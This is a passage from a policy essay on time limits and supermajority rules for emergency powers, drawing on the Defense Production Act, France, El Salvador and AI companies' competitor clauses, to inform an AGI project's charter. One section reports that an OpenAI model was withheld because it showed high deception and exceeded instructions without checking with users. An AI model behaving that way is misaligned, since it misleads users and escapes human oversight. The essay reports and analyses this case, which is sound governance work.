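A few sections of the Act never expire, according to an earlier version of that briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of them covers voluntary agreements, which let competing companies cooperate on national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Trump's munitions order relied on this section. A government that wanted AI companies to pool their research or computing power might well try to use it too, and the Act's sunset clause would not prevent this.

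Administrations of both parties have used or threatened to use the Defense Production Act on AI developers. In October 2023 Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 his administration threatened to use the Act to remove safeguards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow the military unrestricted use of its AI. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that if the company refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Act to make it tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the planned steps unprecedented and expected a massive legal fight.

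The Act's expiry date was then seven months away, so it offered Anthropic no protection against a three-day ultimatum. The episode also shows that the government might use a statute to order a project to waive its safeguards, even after the project's board had refused to renew the waiver. No rule that a project writes for itself can override a lawful order, but a charter could require the company to tell its directors about the order at once and to challenge it in court where there were grounds.

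The DPA Modernization Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and narrow the conditions for using it. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president could demand priority for government contracts only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit looks weaker because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and can keep them in force with the support of 34 senators. A president who thought the country was losing an AI race could declare a national emergency over it and then demand priority for government contracts.

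In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment to the defence bill that would set a firmer limit. The president could not use the Act to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market for more than a year. He could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defence required it, for a maximum of about eighteen months with no further renewal. If the rule covered AI chips, the government could not use the Act to keep them from the project's rivals indefinitely, although AI can change a lot in eighteen months.

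### How often expiry ends a power

Legal scholars who defend temporary laws tend not to promise that many will expire. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen values them mainly because they let legislators decide in stages, acting quickly on a new risk and waiting until they know more before settling on a permanent rule. In *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013), John Ip likewise sees much of their value in the review that a deadline can prompt.

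Even when emergency powers expire, legislators may later restore them. In 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning that dated from 2001. Parliament brought them back in 2013.

The American votes provide a rough test of what an escalator would have added. The table shows the votes in favour of several renewals and the highest of Ackerman's thresholds that each renewal would have met in both houses, as a share of all members. In the House, 60 per cent is 261 votes, 70 per cent is 305 and 80 per cent is 348.

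| Renewal | House | Senate | Highest threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, 2005–06 | 251 | 89 | Simple majority |
| Section 702, 2012 | 301 | 73 | 60 per cent |
| USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 | 338 | 67 | 60 per cent |
| Section 702, 2018 | 256 | 65 | Simple majority |
| Section 702, 2024 | 273 | 60 | 60 per cent |
| Stopgap law with the Defense Production Act, 2026 | 370 | 90 | 80 per cent |

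Section 702 got its second extension in 2018 with 256 votes in the House, five short of the 60 per cent that Ackerman would require at that stage. The third extension, in 2024, fell well short of the 70 per cent he would require next. Ackerman's scheme assumes votes months apart, and these were years apart, but his thresholds applied as written would have ended the programme in 2018.

The programme's supporters would probably have found five more votes, because party leaders stop bargaining when they have enough, and a higher threshold would have made them offer more. The Patriot Act renewal gives an idea of what they would have had to offer. Minow cites it as evidence that fear lasts, but the main bill was ten votes short of 60 per cent in the House. Three months later, 280 members voted for a companion bill that added the safeguards the Senate's holdouts had won. That suggests an escalating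 threshold would often have narrowed powers before it ended any.

The extension of the Defense Production Act was one sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), between sections on overseas food aid and fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The bill's main purpose was to keep federal agencies funded until 11 December. The Senate passed it by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. These margins don't measure support for the Act, because hardly anyone was voting on it specifically. A member who wanted it to expire would have had to vote against the whole package.

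Rounds's plan for section 702 would work the same way. Even an 80 per cent threshold is easy to reach if the renewal is attached to a measure that nobody dares to reject. An AGI project's charter could require the board to vote on emergency authority separately, because directors who would refuse to extend a waiver of safety tests might still approve an annual budget that included the extension.

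## France and El Salvador: emergencies renewed again and again

Legislators in France and El Salvador had to vote on the emergency itself, so no government could attach a renewal to a spending bill. The French parliament extended a state of emergency six times between November 2015 and July 2017, then let it end after writing several of its powers into permanent law. El Salvador's Legislative Assembly has renewed an emergency 57 times since March 2022, although the constitution requires a three-quarters majority for the harshest emergency powers.

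### Six extensions in France

On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a law from 1955, when France was fighting in Algeria. The interior minister could put people under house arrest without charging them. Prefects, the government's local representatives, could order searches of homes at any hour without a judge's warrant. A declaration lasts twelve days unless parliament extends it by an ordinary law.

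The table compares the votes in the National Assembly, which had 577 members, with the thresholds in Ackerman's 2004 proposal.

| Extension | In force until | For and against | Share of all members | Share of votes cast | Ackerman's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | February 2016 | 551 to 6 | 95.5% | 98.9% | Simple majority |
| February 2016 | May 2016 | 212 to 31 | 36.7% | 87.2% | 60% |
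| May 2016 | July 2016 | 46 to 20 | 8.0% | 69.7% | 70% |
| July 2016 | January 2017 | 489 to 26 | 84.7% | 95.0% | 80% |
| December 2016 | July 2017 | 288 to 32 | 49.9% | 90.0% | 80% |
| July 2017 | November 2017 | 137 to 13 | 23.7% | 91.3% | 80% |

The reasons for renewal changed, as the deputy Didier Paris (2017) explains in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*. The third extension was meant to cover the European football championship and the end of the Tour de France, and it left out the power to search homes. On 14 July 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end on 26 July. That evening, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament restored the search power and extended the emergency for six months.

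The fifth extension covered the elections of 2017, when crowds of voters and campaigners might be targets. Parliament also suspended a safeguard for those elections. Under the 1955 law, an extension lapses soon after the government resigns or the Assembly is dissolved, and dissolutions had ended emergencies in 1955 and 1962. French governments resign after national elections, so without the suspension, the new government would have had to ask for the powers again within weeks.

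By then officials were using the powers much less. Prefects had ordered about 4,500 searches by the end of June 2017. Nearly half took place in the first twelve days, and by 2017 prefects were ordering fewer than one a day. The searches led to 30 investigations for terrorist conspiracy. Of the 439 people the minister had put under house arrest, 62 were still under it. According to Didier Paris, most people agreed that the emergency had disrupted terrorist cells in its first days, but its length had drawn criticism.

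### Whether the thresholds would have stopped it

If Ackerman's thresholds count all members, the emergency would have ended in February 2016, because the second extension would have needed 347 votes but got 212. The third extension and the last two would also have failed. The Assemblée nationale's *Scrutin public no 1362* records 288 votes for the fifth extension, one short of a simple majority of all members. Three deputies listed as opponents said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour.

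If the thresholds count only votes cast, every extension passes except the third, which was a single vote short of 70 per cent.

Most of these failures result from low attendance. Deputies tend to stay away when they know the result, and a higher threshold would have brought many of them back. In July 2016, the governing Socialists and the opposition Republicans were the two largest groups and held about 85 per cent of the seats. The Assemblée nationale's *Prorogation de l'état d'urgence* shows that nearly all of their members who voted that month supported the extension. The table is therefore weak evidence that an escalator would have ended the emergency in February 2016.

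An escalating supermajority would still have changed who had to be persuaded. From the third extension onwards, 174 refusals would have been enough to block a renewal, and the Republicans had 198 members. They wanted a tougher emergency. In the Assemblée nationale's record of the May 2016 debate, Éric Ciotti called the third extension a cut-price emergency because it left out searches, and said he had asked for six months both times before. In July he and other Republicans proposed a year.

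Ackerman hoped the rising threshold would give a veto to parties that represented detainees. In France, the veto would have gone first to a party that wanted more police powers, and the Socialists might have won its votes by offering longer extensions or wider searches.

Even defeating the third extension might have brought only a short break. The emergency would have ended in late May, seven weeks before the attack in Nice. Under Ackerman's rule against redeclaring an emergency straight after a lapse, the government would then have needed a 70 per cent majority, and 85 per cent of all deputies voted for the powers that July.

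Deputies also had trouble judging whether the emergency was still necessary. Pierre Lellouche, another Republican, complained in May that it had become almost permanent. He voted for it anyway, because he assumed the government had intelligence to justify it that deputies did not have. A director who can't see a project's reports on its rivals would be in much the same position when the chief executive asked to extend the emergency by another two months.

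### Temporary powers in ordinary law

Just six days after the Paris attacks, a deputy proposed that parliament's law committees use the three months of the first extension to identify counter-terrorism measures to make permanent. He withdrew the proposal, but according to the Assemblée nationale's record, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, the deputy steering the bill, replied that the measures in question were meant to last.

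By July 2017 the French government planned to replace the state of emergency with a permanent law. President Emmanuel Macron promised to lift the emergency that autumn, and his government presented the sixth extension together with a counter-terrorism bill. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of a committee hearing records the plan to end the emergency early if the new law took effect first. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du jeudi 06 juillet 2017* (2017), one left-wing group said it would vote for the extension while it waited for lasting measures, but warned that those measures must not amount to a permanent emergency.

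Macron signed the law on 30 October 2017, and the emergency ended on 1 November. Prefects kept the power to set up security zones around events and to close places of worship that promoted terrorism. The interior minister could still restrict a suspect's movements, and the police could still search homes to prevent terrorism.

In *Permanent Emergency*, a post for a student law journal, Johnson concludes that the emergency ended in form rather than substance. That seems a little too strong. Under the new law, the police needed a judge's permission to search a home. Suspects could be confined to a town or a larger area and made to report to the police at most once a day, whereas house arrest under the emergency could mean staying indoors for part of the day and reporting three times. The new powers could be used only to prevent terrorism, while officials had also used the emergency powers against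 protesters. But the government no longer had to declare an emergency, or ask parliament for more time, before using the new powers.

The four main powers had their own sunset clause and were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament postponed the expiry to July 2021 and then made the powers permanent.

An escalator might have made this outcome more likely, because a government that can't get a supermajority to extend a temporary power may still have the simple majority it needs to pass a permanent one. The Assembly passed the 2017 bill at first reading by 415 votes to 127. The votes in favour came from 72 per cent of its members, which was more than enough for an ordinary law but 47 votes short of the 80 per cent that Ackerman would have required for two more months of emergency.

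In an AGI project, the same thing could happen through a change to the testing policy. Suppose the board has twice let the project release models internally without a bioweapons test, and a third waiver would need seven of nine votes. The chief executive has only five, so she proposes making the test optional instead, which takes a simple majority. The emergency authority expires on time and the ordinary rules return, but they no longer require the test.

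A charter could prevent this by extending the escalating supermajority to changes in the ordinary rules. For a year after an emergency, permanently weakening any check that the project had suspended would require the same majority as another renewal. The rule would sometimes keep a useless test in place, but seven of the nine directors could still remove it during that year, and five could do so afterward.

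Johnson describes another way an emergency can become normal. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament keeps renewing it, partly because other legal rules apply only during an emergency. In an AGI project, staff might sign contracts or build software that worked only while a waiver was in force. Directors would then find each renewal harder to refuse, even if they thought the crisis was over.

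### Fifty-seven renewals in El Salvador

El Salvador's constitution has a tighter timetable than the French law. The Legislative Assembly can suspend certain rights for 30 days, and can renew the suspension for another 30 if the original circumstances persist. Unless the Assembly renews it, the rights return automatically. Three-quarters of all members must agree before the police can hold people for up to 15 days without bringing them before a judge, or before the state can suspend a detainee's right to a lawyer. This threshold is close to Ackerman's highest and applies from the first day.

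The Assembly suspended these rights on 27 March 2022, after a surge of more than 80 killings. The 57th renewal runs until 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026).

| | Until April 2024 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Assembly | 84 | 60 |
| Seats held by Nuevas Ideas, the president's party | 56 | 54 |
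| Votes the constitution requires | 63 | 45 |
| Votes needed at 80 per cent | 68 | 48 |
| Usual votes for renewal | About 67 | 57 |

The first of these Assemblies passed roughly 25 renewals, and an 80 per cent rule might have made them difficult. The original decree got 67 votes, one short of 80 per cent, and most of the later votes were close to 67. Under that rule, 17 members could have ended the emergency by refusing to renew it, and about that many were already not voting for it. The government would probably still have found one more vote, because a few of its 67 already came from outside the governing coalition and opposing the crackdown was unpopular.

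The present Assembly has passed the other 32 or so renewals, and for these the threshold would hardly matter. The 55th renewal got 57 of the 60 votes, according to News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026), and so did the 56th, according to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026). Defeating a renewal at an 80 per cent threshold would take 13 refusals, and all the other parties together have six seats.

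President Nayib Bukele's government points to the fall in violence. News Millenium reports an official count of 1,212 days without a homicide between March 2022 and late September 2026. The official homicide rate fell from 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 1.9 in 2024, but much of that decline came before the emergency, with the rate at about 18 by 2021. The United States accused Bukele's officials of making a secret truce with the gangs. The official figures also leave out some deaths, including people killed by the police. Still, the fall from 18 to about 2 is very large, and many Salvadorans can now walk through neighbourhoods that gangs used to control.

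In a country of about six million people, the police have made more than 93,000 arrests, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). Bukele has acknowledged that thousands of those arrested were innocent and says the government released them. Salvadoran human rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody. One of the main groups, Cristosal, moved its staff abroad in 2025 after the police arrested the head of its anti-corruption team, which makes these deaths harder to count.

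### A renewing body the president controlled

Two years earlier, under the same constitution, the Assembly and the Supreme Court had restrained Bukele. In May 2020, when opposition parties held most of the Assembly's seats, the Assembly did not renew a Covid emergency, and Bukele declared one himself. The Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that hears constitutional cases, suspended his decree within two days.

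Nuevas Ideas won its first majority in February 2021. On 1 May, at the new Assembly's first session, it and its allies dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, and chose replacements that night. A law later that year forced older judges to retire. The new Constitutional Chamber ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which most lawyers had thought the constitution prohibited.

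In June 2023, while the emergency was in force, the Assembly cut its own size from 84 seats to 60 and changed the formula for distributing them. At the next election Nuevas Ideas won 90 per cent of the seats with about 70 per cent of the vote. This is a good example of why Ackerman would forbid changes, during an emergency, to the basic laws that organise the legislature. But the ban would have needed judges willing to enforce it, and the Assembly had already replaced them.

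In 2025 El Salvador's Legislative Assembly made it possible to amend the constitution within a single term by a three-quarters vote, and then abolished presidential term limits. It could remove an escalating supermajority requirement from the constitution in the same way.

The two countries' safeguards failed differently. A new majority won the French Assembly in 2017 and could have refused the sixth extension, but it approved the extension and agreed to keep several of the powers in another form. In El Salvador, the legislators who vote on renewal mostly owe their seats to the president whose powers they are renewing. Raising the threshold for renewal does little to solve that problem, because his party can meet it alone.

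An independent Assembly might still have passed some of the 57 renewals. Polls have put Bukele's approval above 80 per cent for much of his presidency, and Ackerman accepts that renewals would pass if no sizeable minority objected. The 2020 episode suggests that the Assembly's independence mattered, but it concerned a lockdown, and the gang crackdown was probably more popular. We can't tell how long a more independent Assembly would have kept the emergency going, but it could at least have asked for something in return for renewal, such as access to the prisons or a time limit on detention without trial.

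For an AGI project, this means that who votes matters more than the percentage required. A chief executive who appoints his own board can meet any threshold. He could also meet one by shrinking the board. If six of nine directors support him and he can abolish the other three seats, he has a unanimous board of six. A charter could require a fixed number of votes instead of a percentage, so that shrinking the board would make renewal harder.

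### Emergencies and democratic decline across countries

Two countries are too few to show how often democracy erodes during an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the figure to 75 per cent. These are relative increases. If a country's risk of erosion were 4 per cent a year, for example, a 75 per cent increase would make it 7 per cent, so most years under an emergency would still pass without erosion.

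The comparison doesn't show that emergencies cause the damage. A war or a wave of terrorism can lead to an emergency and also harm democracy in other ways. Leaders who already want to weaken their opponents may also be quicker to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. In El Salvador the Assembly replaced the judges ten months before it declared the emergency, so at least part of the decline came first.

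In *Emergencies* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examined countries hit by natural disasters. They found that disasters of a given severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected the result on deaths, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

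That casts doubt on the view that wide emergency powers at least save lives, but countries that give their executives such powers may also have weaker hospitals or less honest officials, and statistical controls rarely remove all such differences. Floods and earthquakes are also very different from an AI race, so the finding may not apply to one.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a legal essay, considers three ways terrorism might damage a democracy, through emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state or a turn to populist politics. It tentatively finds the last two more likely, but warns that the evidence on the whole subject is thin. The finding fits France better than El Salvador, because the lasting change in France was in ordinary police powers.

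In a newer study, *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examines the conditions under which declared emergencies contribute to democratic decline, rather than only how often they do. This is closer to what a drafter needs to know than an average over 60 democracies, which does not separate legislatures that can refuse a renewal from those that can't. Nobody has been able to compare escalators with plain sunset clauses in this way because so few countries have an escalator.

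Studies that count only formal declarations of emergency also miss governments that get similar powers without one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used presidential orders, alongside formal emergency measures, in ways that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Such studies could easily miss South Africa's lockdown for the same reason.

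## AI companies' rules for relaxing safeguards when a rival moves ahead

An AI company can relax its safeguards without declaring an emergency. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a voluntary document that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections required for a model that has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic also explain in theirs what they may do if a competitor builds a dangerous model without similar protections. These terms are the industry's closest known equivalent to an emergency clause, and they have no end date.

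### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. OpenAI rates such a model High if it would make a known danger much worse, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must stop work on the model until it has decided what those safeguards should be.

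On 15 April 2025 OpenAI added an exception that lets it "adjust" the level of safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

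The need for confirmation resembles Ackerman's rule that an attack must already have happened, and it should stop OpenAI from acting on a rumour. It is easy enough to confirm a public release, but much harder to establish what a rival has built in private or how well the rival guards it.

The rest of the procedure is looser. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The exception does not require a board vote or an outside opinion, and the same few people would declare it, benefit from it and decide when it was over. It has no review date, whereas South Africa's minister had to sign a notice every month. OpenAI also does not have to restore the old safeguards if the rival adds the missing ones.

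OpenAI may not need the exception to relax its safeguards. When the advisory group decides whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's carelessness can therefore lower the standard in an ordinary assessment, where the exception's conditions do not apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it can redact or summarise that reasoning.

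In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The latest known version is from April 2025, although OpenAI promised to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level.

### How Anthropic turned an exception into a rule

Anthropic used to have a similar exception in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It argued that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge how much risk AI systems, including its own, were creating and press the US government to regulate them.

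The words "about to" make this trigger easier to meet than OpenAI's, because the company can act on a forecast. But more people had to agree to the change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, would propose it, and the board would have to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

Anthropic is not known to have used the footnote, but it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in its July version, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Those recommendations include security strong enough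 to keep model weights from very well-resourced attackers. The company also dropped its commitment to pause, though according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it did not lower any protection already in place.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive, speaking to TIME, asked why the company should bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead".

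A company has to invoke an exception and defend it. If its ordinary rules already take competition into account, it may have no exception to invoke. France made a similar change in 2017, when parliament let the state of emergency end but kept several of its powers in ordinary law.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, replies that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both seem right. The policy did include the warning, but the same account admits that it was easy to read the policy as a promise.

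The new policy has a better procedure than the old footnote. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a risk report on its models. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by a comparison with competitors, it must publish that comparison and explain how it affected the decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, but when the comparison plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve it too.

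This is the strongest check in any of these documents. It is also a little like a renewal vote, because the reports recur and the company has to make its case again a few months later. However, the policy does not define what counts as a major role or provide for taking a model out of use if the trust refuses to approve the next report.

The directors could also get around the trust's veto more easily, by removing it from the policy. The trust has to approve the report, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, and doesn't need its consent. The policy had five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, though, and one in April let the trust demand an outside review of a risk report.

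| | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Anthropic finds industry-wide risk high and relies on a comparison with rivals |
| Evidence | "Rigorously confirm" | No standard of proof | A published comparison with competitors |
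| Who must agree | Company leaders | Chief executive, scaling officer and board | The same, plus the trust, if the comparison plays a "major role" |
| Who hears of it | The public | The public and the US government | The public, with redactions |
| End date | None | None | None, but a new report every three to six months |
| What returns afterwards | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

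In one of its new commitments, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that could do its own researchers' jobs, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

This commitment to pause expires when a rival catches up, whether or not the model has become any safer. The pause could therefore end just when the company is under the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to do so.

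Google DeepMind's position is vaguer. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some of the company's safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That sentence does not authorise the company to lower its safeguards, but the company could cite it as a reason for doing so, without the conditions that OpenAI set itself.

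According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind must internally approve a model with critical capabilities before releasing it widely. The company also makes a qualified promise to inform governments when it judges that a model poses a serious, unaddressed risk to the public. A reviewer, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section thin and thought that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

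### When one company's restraint helps

The case for these clauses is that people face the risk from every company's models at once. Suppose a rival sells a model that will help anyone make a known biological weapon. A terrorist can use that model, so OpenAI's own filters will prevent few attacks, and they may still get in the way of honest biologists. If OpenAI withdraws its model, its customers may move to the rival, which makes the world less safe if the rival is careless.

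I find this fairly convincing for misuse, where an attacker can pick the least protected model, but much less convincing for a model that might escape control. A rival's runaway model doesn't make another company's model any less likely to escape, and each one adds to the danger. OpenAI's exception applies to both kinds of risk, since its category for AI research includes the danger that people lose control of the system. A drafter could reasonably allow the exception for misuse and refuse it for loss of control.

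Even for misuse, the argument depends on the two models being about equally capable. If the careful company's model is much better at designing a pathogen, an attacker has good reason to want it, so its safeguards still matter a great deal.

Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. If they are right, a careless rival is mainly a reason to seek rules that apply to every company. Anthropic's policy at least requires it to report what it has done to get such rules, which OpenAI's exception does not require of OpenAI.

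### How one exception leads to another

OpenAI's clause drew criticism immediately. Those who responded included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival (Fortune, 2025). The obvious worry is that once one company makes an exception, others will use it to justify their own.

This could happen even if everybody reasons carefully. Suppose a reckless company releases a model that creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Five other companies then each drop a safeguard, and each adds one percentage point to the risk. Each can truthfully argue that its own contribution is small, but together they raise the chance to 15 per cent. The last company adds its point to a risk that is already 14 per cent, so its contribution looks even smaller than that of the first of the five.

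Ackerman's escalator makes each extension harder to get than the one before. Here, each exception makes the next one easier to justify.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit how far its safeguards could fall. If every company made and kept that promise, none would sink to the level of the most reckless developer. But they could all end up just above that level, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for the rest. Companies might also honestly disagree about which of them was more protective if, for example, one had better filters and another had better security against theft.

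Restoring the safeguards would also be difficult. If the reckless company has published its model's weights, people will keep copies, so the original reason for the exception may last for years. If it has kept the weights private and later repairs the model, the other five companies will have relaxed their safeguards by then, and each can cite the other four as a reason to delay restoring them. A fixed end date would help because every company would have to justify its exception again, rather than assume the original justification still held.

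Anthropic's policy could in principle also start a chain of companies tightening their safeguards. If all its competitors near the frontier can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own models until it does. But the promise requires strong evidence about every one of these competitors, so a single secretive one would keep it from taking effect. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information.

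The chain of exceptions is still only a prediction, since no company is known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI has probably not used its exception, because doing so requires a public announcement, but rivals' models may still have affected its ordinary assessments. Anthropic came closest to starting such a chain when it rewrote its policy, citing what competitors might do, before the situation it feared had arisen.

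### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also shown restraint in the middle of a race. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

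Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the new model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI gave up that improvement when it could have released the model anyway and blamed the competition.

Still, this was not a very hard test of the competitor clause. OpenAI already had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so commercial interest may have favored the same decision as safety. A rival's carelessness would also have been a weak excuse, because it would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra more honest.

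A harder case would be a popular, well-behaved model that could help someone build a weapon, when a competitor was already selling a similar model. OpenAI wrote its exception for that situation, and nobody has yet seen what the company would do in it.

### The White House Accord and the law

The day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord commits them to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI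 Safety* reported that the signatories consider it "morally binding" and that federal legislation may follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

None of the reported terms limits how long a company may relax a safeguard or requires it to set a date for restoring one. If the internal controls turn out to require a company to record every exception and its end date, an auditor can check whether the company restored the safeguard on time. If they only require the company to follow its own framework, an auditor would have to pass any exception the framework permits.

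California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has the same weakness, although it is a binding law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. But a company that uses an exception written into its framework is still following the framework, and the Act does not appear to limit how long an exception can last. A company could also change the rule itself, as Anthropic did in February, and under the Act it would have to explain the change but not reverse it.

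OpenAI describes how it meets its duties under the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Relaxing a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework would therefore not release OpenAI from those duties. The law and the code could set a minimum standard if OpenAI relaxed its voluntary promises, but only for the safeguards they cover.

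## A draft emergency clause for an AGI project, tested on three crises

Neither the AI companies' rules for relaxing safeguards nor the existing designs for government-run AGI projects include an end date. The project designs do provide much of what a time limit would depend on, including a board with real authority, a way to stop work quickly and a way for staff to object.

### What the published designs offer

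Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing the project's board much as the United States appoints the heads of two nuclear safety agencies. Each agency is led by up to five people, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. On one, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, no party may hold more than three seats.

Her board would decide reversible matters, such as a new evaluation technique, by simple majority. It would need a supermajority for decisions that are hard to undo and at four points in a model's development, from the start of training to each time the model gets access to more systems. Before each vote, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe.

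Staff at an AGI project who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel, as engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. The commission's panels have three members, ideally experts from outside the objector's chain of command. The project could let a representative speak for the objector, who would stay anonymous and could appeal.

Hastings-Woodhouse does not limit how long any emergency measure could last.

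Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* comes closest to proposing such a limit. In it, Forethought asks for somebody to write a template for a government AGI project that includes sunset clauses. Forethought expects a government to design such a project in response to a crisis, using whatever template already exists. The interim arrangement that Forethought suggests in *AGI and World Government* would put a time limit on the governance of the whole project, not on its emergency powers.

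No known published proposal puts a time limit on an AGI project's emergency powers, so the clause below is only an illustration. It combines Hastings-Woodhouse's design with lessons from the political cases.

### The draft clause

The draft assumes a board of nine directors whom the chief executive can neither appoint nor dismiss.

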